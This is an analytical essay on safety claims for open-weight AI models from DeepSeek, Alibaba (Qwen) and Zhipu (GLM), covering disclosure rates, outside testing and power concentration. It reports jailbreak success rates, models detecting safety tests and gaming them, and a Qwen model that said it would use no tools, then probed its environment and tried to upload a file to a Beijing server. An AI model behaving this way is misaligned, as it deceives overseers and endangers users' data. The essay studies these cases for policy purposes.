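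SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, later counted how often Chinese developers publish such results. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count. Nine of those 31 models, or 1.1% of the total, had results available at or before launch. Going by the dates above, R1 is among the other 22, whose results came after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The developers of the remaining 13 presumably published something about safety but no result for the model itself.

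The percentages probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The nine companies released 857 models, an average of about 95 each, so many must be minor variants. A developer that tests its best model carefully and then publishes ten smaller versions without separate tests would do badly in this count. The companies could also have tested models privately, as China Economic Review notes. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful, since those are most likely to be dangerous.

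The count also can't show whether openness makes developers more or less forthcoming. Some of the nine companies also have closed models, and the published figures don't separate these from the open ones or include American companies for comparison. But these companies release most of the world's strongest open-weight models, so the total would be much higher than 31 if publishing weights generally led developers to publish safety results too.

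### What closed developers disclose

By contrast, the leading American companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models and much of their training methods secret, but they usually publish safety results when they launch a major model. Transformer noted that by December 2025 all three had warned that their models were close to being truly dangerous, above all by helping novices to develop biological weapons. Guo and colleagues did not measure such dangers for R1.

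The closed companies aren't fully transparent either. They choose what to test and what to report, and outsiders without the weights can check only part of it. The highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, which covers companies' safety practices more generally, was Anthropic's C+. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models, but adds that Chinese companies had generally been less open about safety than American ones.

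Outsiders can test R1 without any filters, but they can test a closed model only with its owner's filters in place. DeepSeek had to test Claude and o1 this way, so its table can't show how either would behave without the filters. Anthropic and OpenAI can find out, but everyone else has to rely on what they choose to publish. Not knowing how a model behaves without filters matters less for a closed model than it would for R1, as long as nobody steals the weights.

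### Whether outsiders can run the missing tests

Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that if a developer doesn't publish safety results, other people can download the model and test its safety themselves. They may even do it better, since they have no product to protect.

Outside researchers do test open Chinese models for safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, released in April 2025, five months before the *Nature* paper, found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts harmfully and could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek's own figures later broadly supported these findings. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, the AI assessment company Holistic AI found that an experimental version of V3.2 gave safe responses to 94% of prompts and resisted 87% of jailbreaks. The figures for a version of Moonshot's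 Kimi K2 were 81% and 42%. The newsletter Import AI describes a study of roughly 100 pages in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. Governments have also tested Chinese models.

Much of this testing doesn't require weights, however. Holistic AI ran the same tests on Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5, which are both closed. Having the weights lets outsiders test a model without its developer's filter. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, outsiders who tried jailbreaks on its service would have seen something like the 4.3% in the table and could not have discovered that the figure was 85.9% without the filter. This is the best evidence R1 provides for the transparency claim, but it is also a slightly awkward argument for publishing weights, because publishing them gives everyone else access to the unfiltered model.

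Testers who have the weights but not the training data still can't check whether the developer trained the model on their questions or very similar ones, so a good score may only reflect memorisation. One remedy is to use questions written after the training ended, as Guo and colleagues did for mathematics. R1 solved about 80% of the problems from a 2024 American competition and 75% of those from the 2025 edition, so it can't have relied mainly on memorised answers. The competition provides new questions every year, but safety testers have to keep writing their own.

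People who have the weights also can't verify what a developer says about where its training data came from. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model, on which they built R1, learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose, which may well be true. Someone with the weights could show that R1 sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but that could happen whether DeepSeek included the answers deliberately or by accident.

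Proving that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or a hidden behaviour is also hard. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may not have the knowledge, or it may refuse only because of training that is easily undone. Testers can fine-tune the refusals away and ask again, which they can't do as freely with a closed model. A correct answer then shows that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong one may only mean that they haven't found the right way to ask. Testers can also try a million prompts without triggering a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase, whereas the training data might have shown it to them directly.

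Newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes outside tests harder to interpret. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research reported this for models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Within a few months, Chinese models went from hardly ever recognising tests to doing so almost as often as American ones (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). A model that behaves better when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good score, whoever runs the test. Open weights help a little, because anyone who runs V4 Pro can read in full the reasoning it writes before answering, where it noted that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

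The most serious problem with relying on outsiders is that they can usually start testing only after the developer has published the weights, when the results can no longer affect the decision to publish. Hashim's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and although the model was eventually withdrawn from its official page, copies still circulate widely. A developer could avoid this problem by giving independent testers the weights a few weeks before everyone else.

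## Alibaba's Qwen and the claim that outsiders find flaws

Testing a model after its release can still make people safer, as long as somebody fixes the flaws testers find. Alibaba's Qwen is a good test case because people have built more derivatives on it than on any other family of open models. If large numbers of outsiders make a model safer, Qwen should benefit more than most.

### What Alibaba has claimed

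The clearest statement of the claim is in Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?*, an undated page on the company's website. It argues that access to weights, documentation and evaluation tools lets researchers, companies and civil society examine how Alibaba's models work, which "helps identify vulnerabilities early" and makes the models safer and more reliable. Alibaba's *Our Approach* also credits a global community of users with strengthening the models over time. Neither page gives an example of a vulnerability that an outsider found or explains how to report one.

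Most of what Alibaba has written about open weights concerns other benefits, such as lower costs for small firms, models that customers can adapt, and the option to keep data in-house. *Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey*, published in February 2025 on Alizila, the company's news site, lists wider access, scientific research, transparency and innovation as the aims. Its entry on transparency overstates the case by telling readers that they can inspect training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba hadn't identified the public datasets, web crawlers or licensed sources behind Qwen3, its main model family of 2025.

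Alibaba's executives have said even less about safety. When the first Qwen models came out in August 2023, Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, said the aim was to "enable more developers to reap the benefits of generative AI" (TechNode, 2023). Two years later, he was still talking about helping developers and companies of all sizes, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

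Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that many of the decisions came about by chance. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he recalls that a junior colleague urged him to release a small experimental model because master's and PhD students couldn't afford to experiment on a larger one and would otherwise graduate late. Phone manufacturers then asked for a size in between. In 2024 Lin had given a more commercial reason to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, saying that the developers using Qwen "are mainly the core engineers at our potential customers".

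Alibaba's safety case for open weights is only a few sentences on its website, and the company hasn't supplied evidence that outsiders find flaws. The claim may still be true, since a company selling cloud services has obvious reasons to talk about cost instead of safety.

### The safety work it has described

The company has written more about how it makes its models safe. In April 2025, Alibaba and a government standards institute published a chapter on safety, which was summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Before releasing a model, Alibaba's staff attack it on a platform called Moyu, which simulates real deployments. A second tool, RedChain, automatically generates attacks in several languages, using text and images and spreading some attacks over several messages. Once a service is running, it answers common questions from a library of approved replies and screens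 other questions and answers for harmful or non-compliant content.

The newsletter called this rare openness from a major Chinese developer. It also noted that most of the work was about complying with Chinese regulations, and that Alibaba didn't discuss catastrophic risks.

People who download Qwen benefit from the training and from the attacks on Moyu, but the approved replies and the screening stay on Alibaba's servers. Enforcement of the rules in Alibaba's *Model Governance*, which prohibit uses such as fraud, terrorism and child abuse, is also limited to those servers. Alibaba relies on automated checks, human review and reports from users, and it can suspend an offender's access, but someone running Qwen on their own computer has no account for it to suspend.

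Alibaba seems to have recognised this problem. In the April 2025 chapter, it suggested that licences for open AI might need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source licences, depending on the model's capability and risk. But it has not followed this suggestion in practice. In December 2026 it released Qwen4-35B-A3B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

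Alibaba has also disclosed little about the results of its safety work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. For its entry on Qwen3, Stanford CRFM found no published list of the risks Alibaba considered, no test results for those risks, and no measurement of how much the safety training helped. Companies with open flagship models scored better on average, but mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Judging by the group averages, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored about 40.

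### From a flaw to a repair

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if reporting, retraining and the replacement of old copies all follow.

Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, and the testers work independently. The chance that at least one of *n* testers finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 testers and 95% for 300. This is the appeal of having many testers, as in open-source software. But if they all run the same public set of questions, 300 testers may find little more than one would.

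Attackers also benefit from this kind of search. If another 30 equally skilled people are looking for something to exploit, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw, and they won't report it.

If 300 testers have a 0.95 chance of finding a given flaw, Alibaba learns of and repairs 80% of the flaws they find, and users replace 40% of their copies, the chance that a given copy ends up repaired is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 30%. Having 3,000 testers would raise it only to 32%, while persuading users to replace twice as many copies would raise it to 61%. A closed model with just 100 testers would reach 51%, because users would not have to replace their copies.

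With different numbers, the open model could be safer, especially if having the weights makes each tester much better at finding flaws or if the closed developer ignores reports. But once a model has a few hundred competent testers, adding more does little, and the later steps matter most.

### What outsiders have found

Outsiders do find flaws in Qwen and similar models. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published an assessment of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT tested the models on writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. It checked whether they malfunctioned, such as by producing faulty or invented code, and whether they would help with misuse, such as writing malware. AI Safety in China describes the design and results.

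CAICT rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against more advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

This is the sort of scrutiny Alibaba describes, and it comes from an organisation with a central role in Chinese AI standards, so developers have good reason to pay attention. However, the totals combine three companies and don't show how Qwen did on its own. CAICT also tested the models by prompting them and examining the output, which mostly works through an API too. The figures include no closed models or ordinary hacking tools for comparison, so they don't establish how much risk the open models add.

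A more specific example came in October 2026 from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models and competes with Alibaba. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported a problem with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to NVIDIA, Alibaba had released that model so developers could try out the design of the coming Qwen4 models.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, as part of a Microsoft test for AI security analysts. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the machine's network settings, and tried to upload a short piece of placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test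 environment blocked the upload.

Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. Cohere acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and other researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely. The model tried to upload placeholder text, which would presumably be of little use for espionage. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced an ordinary detection rule.

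The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. By the formula above, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. A small group of auditors could easily miss it, so this flaw supports the case for having many testers.

Cohere might have caught the problem through an API, since an AI agent's commands can run on the tester's machine even when the model runs elsewhere. But downloading the model let Cohere make as many calls as its computing budget allowed, and anyone who doubts the result can run exactly the same model. The flaw also harms the user, so companies that run Qwen on confidential files have good reason to want a fixed version.

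### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research on Qwen would be impossible, or at least much harder, with a closed model. One example is *SafeMLRM*, an April 2025 study by researchers in China and Singapore, which AI Safety in China summarises. It examined how training image-and-text models to reason step by step affects their safety. It compared five open reasoning models, including one that other developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with the models they came from.

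Jailbreaks were 37% more likely to succeed against the reasoning models. The gap was much larger for some subjects, such as illegal activity, where the models were about 25 times as vulnerable. In about 16% of the cases where a jailbreak had corrupted a model's reasoning, the final answer was still safe.

The comparison requires access to the model before and after an outsider retrains it. If Qwen were closed, Alibaba could still have made the comparison privately, but independent researchers could have done so only within the limits of whatever fine-tuning service the company offered. They also needed to read the model's reasoning, which some closed developers hide.

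The same issue of the newsletter also describes a study from Beijing Foreign Studies University in which researchers recorded which of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, became active in connection with particular social values. They then switched those neurons off to see how the model's behaviour changed. Nobody can do this through an ordinary API. It requires a model's weights, although those of another open model would work as well as Qwen's.

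This kind of research may be the best safety argument for publishing Qwen's weights, because its value doesn't depend on anyone replacing an old copy. If training a model to reason tends to weaken its safeguards, every developer, including those that keep their weights closed, can use that knowledge for its next model. This argument differs somewhat from the one on Alibaba's website, because the research improves general knowledge and not necessarily Qwen.

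### Reporting and repairing flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in Qwen has little guidance on what to do next. Stanford CRFM gave Qwen3 zero for a bug bounty (rewards for reporting flaws), a published process for disclosing flaws, and a statement on whether Alibaba might sue researchers who test its models in good faith. It also gave zeros for policies on reporting security and misuse incidents.

Alibaba could have earned the first three points just by stating that it had no such policies, so the zeros show only that researchers found no public information. Wan and colleagues explain that they gathered the information on Alibaba and five other companies themselves and may have missed something. Still, if Alibaba expects outsiders to find vulnerabilities early, it could easily tell them where to send their findings.

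Cohere could publish its finding and count on press coverage. A graduate student who discovers a reliable jailbreak has a harder choice, because publishing it would let attackers use it on every existing copy, but Alibaba may never fix it if she keeps quiet.

Researchers have more legal freedom with downloaded weights than with Qwen's hosted chat service. The service's terms forbid users from testing its security measures for weaknesses or jailbreaking it, while the Apache licence on the downloaded model puts no limits on use. A researcher who attacks her own copy doesn't risk losing her account. This is an advantage of open weights over an API, though Alibaba could give outsiders much of the same freedom by changing its terms.

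Publicising a flaw doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it, either. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a publicly known weakness in one DeepSeek model persisted in its successor. Alibaba may do better than DeepSeek, but to show this convincingly, it would need an example of a flaw that outsiders reported in one version of Qwen and could no longer find in the next.

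The attempted upload could become such an example. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when Cohere announced its finding, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). For Qwen4-Max, launched three weeks later, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve skill at cyberattacks, kept data on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

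*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents these changes as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models by Cohere and others. But the changes are aimed at people who misuse a model, and wouldn't obviously stop a model from uploading files without being asked. Checking whether Alibaba has fixed that problem would take several hundred thousand calls to the new open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

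### More than 100,000 derivatives

Even if Alibaba fixed a flaw perfectly, most of the Qwen family would remain unchanged at first. Alizila counted over 90,000 Qwen derivatives in February 2025. That November, the World Internet Conference (2025) reported more than 170,000 derivatives and over 600 million downloads. These figures don't measure how many copies are still in use or how many users have replaced theirs.

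Alibaba can make customers of its hosted models switch to newer versions by withdrawing old ones. Stanford CRFM quotes Alibaba's policy of giving 30 days' notice before it withdraws a dated version of a model and three months' notice for a main one, with emails to customers who have used the model recently. People who downloaded Qwen can learn about new versions from a public change log, but nobody makes them check it or switch.

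Derivatives are even harder to update. If a hospital has fine-tuned Qwen on its own records and Alibaba then releases a repaired version, that version won't include the hospital's changes. The hospital's staff have to repeat the fine-tuning, check that the result still works, and check that the fine-tuning hasn't undone the repair. *SafeMLRM* gives them good reason to worry about the last point. Other derivatives have no one maintaining them. The students whom Lin's colleague wanted to help have presumably graduated, and some of the models they published may still be available.

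Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a flaw as well as create new ones, so some derivatives won't have the original flaw. But if a flaw affected all 170,000, and the makers of, for illustration, one in ten rebuilt theirs from a repaired version, 153,000 would still have it. The makers who rebuilt theirs would probably be those with the most careful users.

### Why Alibaba keeps some models closed

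Alibaba's own releases show that it gives outside scrutiny limited priority. It has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models, but it has usually kept the largest, which it calls Max, for paying customers.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, text only |
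| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open |

Qwen3-Max was already closed when The Strategist described Qwen3.7 as a quiet retreat from open flagships. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* calls Qwen3.7-Max proprietary too. Alibaba departed from this practice in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model with weights that anyone could download, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba (2026) described it as the most powerful Qwen to date, with 2.4 trillion parameters (weights). Qwen4-Max, launched little more than three months later, is the same size and closed.

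Alibaba has the most widely adapted open models in the world, but it gives a safety reason for keeping its best models closed. On the same page where it argues that openness reveals vulnerabilities early, it says it offers its most capable models only through its own tools and API to balance safety against the benefits of public access. Hosting a model lets the company watch for misuse, enforce its rules and keep updating the safeguards, which is the main argument against open weights.

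Alibaba's reason, that its most capable model needs monitoring and updates, is a good one, but it doesn't fit the company's behaviour well. If monitoring and updates were essential, Alibaba shouldn't have released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. If Qwen3.8-Max didn't need them, Alibaba would have to explain what makes Qwen4-Max more dangerous. A better model might well cross some threshold, and Alibaba's new safety training suggests that it has thought about cyberattacks and weapons. But Alibaba removed attack data and still kept the weights closed, even though that precaution is most useful for an open model, whose users can strip out trained refusals.

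Revenue explains the closed models more easily. Cheung and Wang describe a disagreement inside Alibaba that Chinese media reported in January 2026. The technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about income from the API. The dispute may have contributed to Zhou Jingren's departure. In this account, neither side was arguing about safety. Alibaba still had something to sell after it released Qwen3.8-Max, because the hosted model could handle images and the downloadable one couldn't. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $4.50 per million that the model generates. This income would be harder to protect if other companies could host the same model.

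Politics and competition probably explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. The Strategist attributes the decision to Xi Jinping's endorsement of openness at the World AI Conference, since Alibaba announced it on 19 July, a few days after his speech. Moonshot had also just unveiled Kimi K3 and was about to publish its weights, so keeping Qwen closed would have looked ungenerous by comparison. The timing fits both explanations, and neither has much to do with finding flaws.

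Safety may still have influenced some of these decisions. Alibaba could make that explanation more believable by publishing a test of dangerous capabilities that Qwen3.8-Max passed and Qwen4-Max failed. Until it does, revenue is the better explanation for the closed models. Because Qwen4-Max is closed, outsiders can't run Alibaba's best model on their own machines. If the terms for Qwen's chat service still apply, they also aren't allowed to jailbreak the model there.

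## Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and the claim that openness spreads power

Companies that build on a closed model such as Qwen4-Max can quickly lose access if its owner, or the owner's government, cuts them off. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Within a day Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, promising to let anyone download the weights. A month later Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in a memo that AI is safer when no small group controls it.

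### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong protections against use for hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer protections, to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune reported. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive was the first US use of export controls on an AI model instead of on chips, as Graylin and Rosenwasser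 (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic plays down the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic obviously wanted its models back, but it names the models it tested, so others can check the results.

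Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Tang called restrictions like the American ones regrettable.

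Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as the market's reply to the order and say the timing was no coincidence. The slogan may well have been a reply. But Zhipu can't have built the model in response, because the order reached Anthropic early on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and training a model with 753 billion weights takes longer than a day. More likely, Zhipu had already finished the model, and the order gave it an ideal opportunity to sell it.

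### Tang's memo

Tang sent his memo on 11 July under the title 巨浪已来, "The giant wave has arrived". It was nominally internal, but Tang presumably expected outsiders to read it. The text in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026) is also addressed to "partners" who care about the future of AI, and journalists had it within a day.

According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible rather than controlled by a select few, and that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. He also called safety "the fundamental prerequisite" for any technology powerful enough to alter civilisation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

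Much of the rest concerns a plan called Touch High, which puts long-term research into artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across the board) ahead of quick commercial returns. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists its four priorities:

- models that can carry out long, complex projects
- teams of AI agents that debate, review each other's code and allocate resources on their own
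- models that train themselves, creating new knowledge by playing against each other
- safety constraints that grow stronger as the models become more capable

The Standard translates the last priority as "ultimate security governance" and TechNode as "extreme safety governance", so 安全 is again rendered as both "security" and "safety". TechNode also reports that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions from its internal activity, as a major direction for safety research. It could help Zhipu notice, for instance, that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The other three priorities make this work more urgent, since agents that manage themselves and models that generate their own training material will be harder for people to supervise.

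Tang's research plans address whether people can control AI, while his defence of openness addresses who controls it. Solving the first problem could make the second worse. Today, a government that wants to do something terrible needs soldiers and officials who will go along with it, but with enough obedient AI agents it might not need them.

Tang's argument for openness, with the missing steps filled in, goes roughly like this. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it power over everyone else. A small group with that much power may abuse it or make mistakes that nobody can correct. If the technology is widely available, other people can use it, examine it and resist those who misuse it. Barriers such as the American order keep it in fewer hands, so they make the world less safe even when their purpose is security.

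Most people would accept the first two steps if AI becomes as capable as Tang expects. The third is harder to judge because having a copy of a model protects people against some kinds of power much better than others. A supplier can cut off its customers, a few companies can dominate a market, and one company or country can get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

### Cutting off access

Published weights are most useful as protection against a supplier cutting off access. A hospital in Jakarta that had built its software on Fable 5, for example, would have lost access to the model overnight. If the hospital had been running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, neither Washington, Beijing nor Zhipu could have switched it off. Cheung and Wang cite two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who point out that buying from a domestic company doesn't remove this risk. A closed domestic model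 keeps data inside the country and lets the authorities oversee it, but the owner can still end the service.

Some governments already use open models this way. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own Qwen-based model shortly after the American order.

However, GLM-5.2 was only a partial replacement for what Anthropic had withdrawn. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, and Zhipu's own comparison puts one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, ahead of GLM-5.2 on 15 of 19 tests. Many customers who lost Fable could have switched to Opus 4.8 instead, though they would have paid more than for GLM-5.2 and might have worried about another order.

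A bigger problem for the organisations that lost Mythos was that GLM-5.2 couldn't replace it at exploiting software flaws, the task that made Mythos special. Willison quotes results from a later test in which Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs. An earlier version of Mythos took full control of the program in 6% of its attempts, but GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.2 could still be useful for other defensive work, as Hugging Face found that summer.

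A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Flo Crivello, founder of the start-up Lindy AI, told Bloomberg that his company had moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek in June and was saving 90% on the cost of running AI. He thought that losing access to Chinese models "would have a pretty major impact". Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, but Lindy competes with companies that will use next year's models, so it needs someone to keep publishing new weights.

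Losing a model is a commercial problem for most customers, but it is also a safety problem for those who use the model to protect something. Anthropic had released Mythos, for example, specifically for defence. The Next Web mentions an open letter in which 100 cybersecurity experts argued that the American ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway.

### Monopoly

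Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market. When many firms can host the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that Zhipu's subscription cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, Chinese models accounted for 63% of American firms' use in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Bloomberg notes that this leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the true share must be lower. Still, American companies face serious competition from models that anyone can download.

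But very few organisations can produce these models. Cheung and Wang report that America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025. Their Chinese rivals spent less than $40 billion between them. Even the smaller sum is far beyond what a university, a hospital or most governments could afford. These institutions can adapt GLM-5.2 to their own needs, but they can't train its successor, so they still depend on Zhipu or one of a handful of similar companies.

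Those companies can change their minds. Zhipu released GLM-5 Turbo only under a proprietary licence, according to OODA Loop, a month before it published GLM-5.1 openly. GLM-5.2 came with almost no conditions, but GLM-5.3 has its own licence. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). In November 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 for subscribers, saying that it would release the weights "responsibly" after further safety work.

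There may be good reasons for each of these decisions. For example, a cloud company with millions of customers can spread a dangerous model faster than a small company can. But Zhipu made the decisions alone, and people who had downloaded its earlier models had no say in them. Tang wrote of "oversight" as well as participation and sharing, but published weights provide much less oversight than participation or sharing, because they let outsiders examine Zhipu's existing models without giving them any influence over future ones.

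The Chinese government could also end the supply. Around the time Tang wrote his memo, officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best models. The Next Web points out that if they do impose limits, the world's main source of free models near the frontier will close just as America restricts its own.

Supplying free models can also give the supplier power. Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and recommends it. A government that builds its public services on Chinese models, trains its engineers to use them and adopts the matching standards may find it expensive to switch to other models, even though it has all the model files on its own computers.

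### Decisive power

The most serious danger is that one actor gains so much power through AI that nobody else can stop it. A government might disable its rivals' defences before they can respond, or a company's AI might improve itself so quickly that competitors never catch up. Published weights offer little protection against this, because whoever is ahead can keep their best model secret.

The leader can also download everything its rivals publish. If Zhipu discovers something that Anthropic doesn't know and releases a model that uses it, Anthropic can study the model while keeping its own discoveries private. Publishing helps other followers catch up with Zhipu, but it doesn't necessarily bring any of them closer to the leader.

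Even two countries with the same model would not be equally powerful, because the one with more chips could run more copies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. If both countries used all their computing power to run the same model, America could run about 20 copies for every Chinese one.

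字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) summarises a post in which Tang explains why the number of copies matters, using the example of a hacker looking for a flaw in a program. An AI needn't be more talented than the best hackers, because it can work around the clock and thousands of copies can try different approaches at once. An actor's power therefore depends partly on how many copies it can run, not only on whether it has the weights.

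A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in an interview that he thought publishing the weights of China's largest models made little difference to national security. He argued that most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that open weights are dangerous, but it also undermines Tang's case, because hardly anyone could run enough copies of a model to resist a country either.

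The best reply is that openness keeps the leader's advantage small. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, described China's open-source strategy to Bloomberg as one in which "everyone is building on top of each other". If sharing their work keeps Chinese companies a few months behind the frontier instead of years behind, an American company has less time to exploit its lead. This could be a real benefit, but it comes largely from sharing methods, which a company can publish without releasing the weights.

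The argument also depends on Zhipu continuing to release its models openly if it takes the lead. Tang wrote in the memo that "anything short of the summit is failure." If Zhipu is the first to build a model that can train its own successors, it will be in the position he warns about. Nothing obliges the company to publish such a model, and its shareholders and government would both have reasons to object.

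### Hostile actors

Critics object that spreading a dangerous capability also gives it to hostile people. Tang's tireless hacker could just as easily work for a criminal gang. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the American export controls, but they accept that a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can remove the safeguards himself.

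Zhipu's next model made this objection more pressing. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts on the test that GLM-5.2 had failed completely. The earlier version of Mythos had done so in 6%. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after two weeks of extra safety checks. Anyone with the hardware could then download a model with an ability that no GLM model had shown ten weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had offered only to organisations it trusted.

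The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many organisations have the capability to carry one out. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of using it for a serious attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 0.5% with 5 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000.

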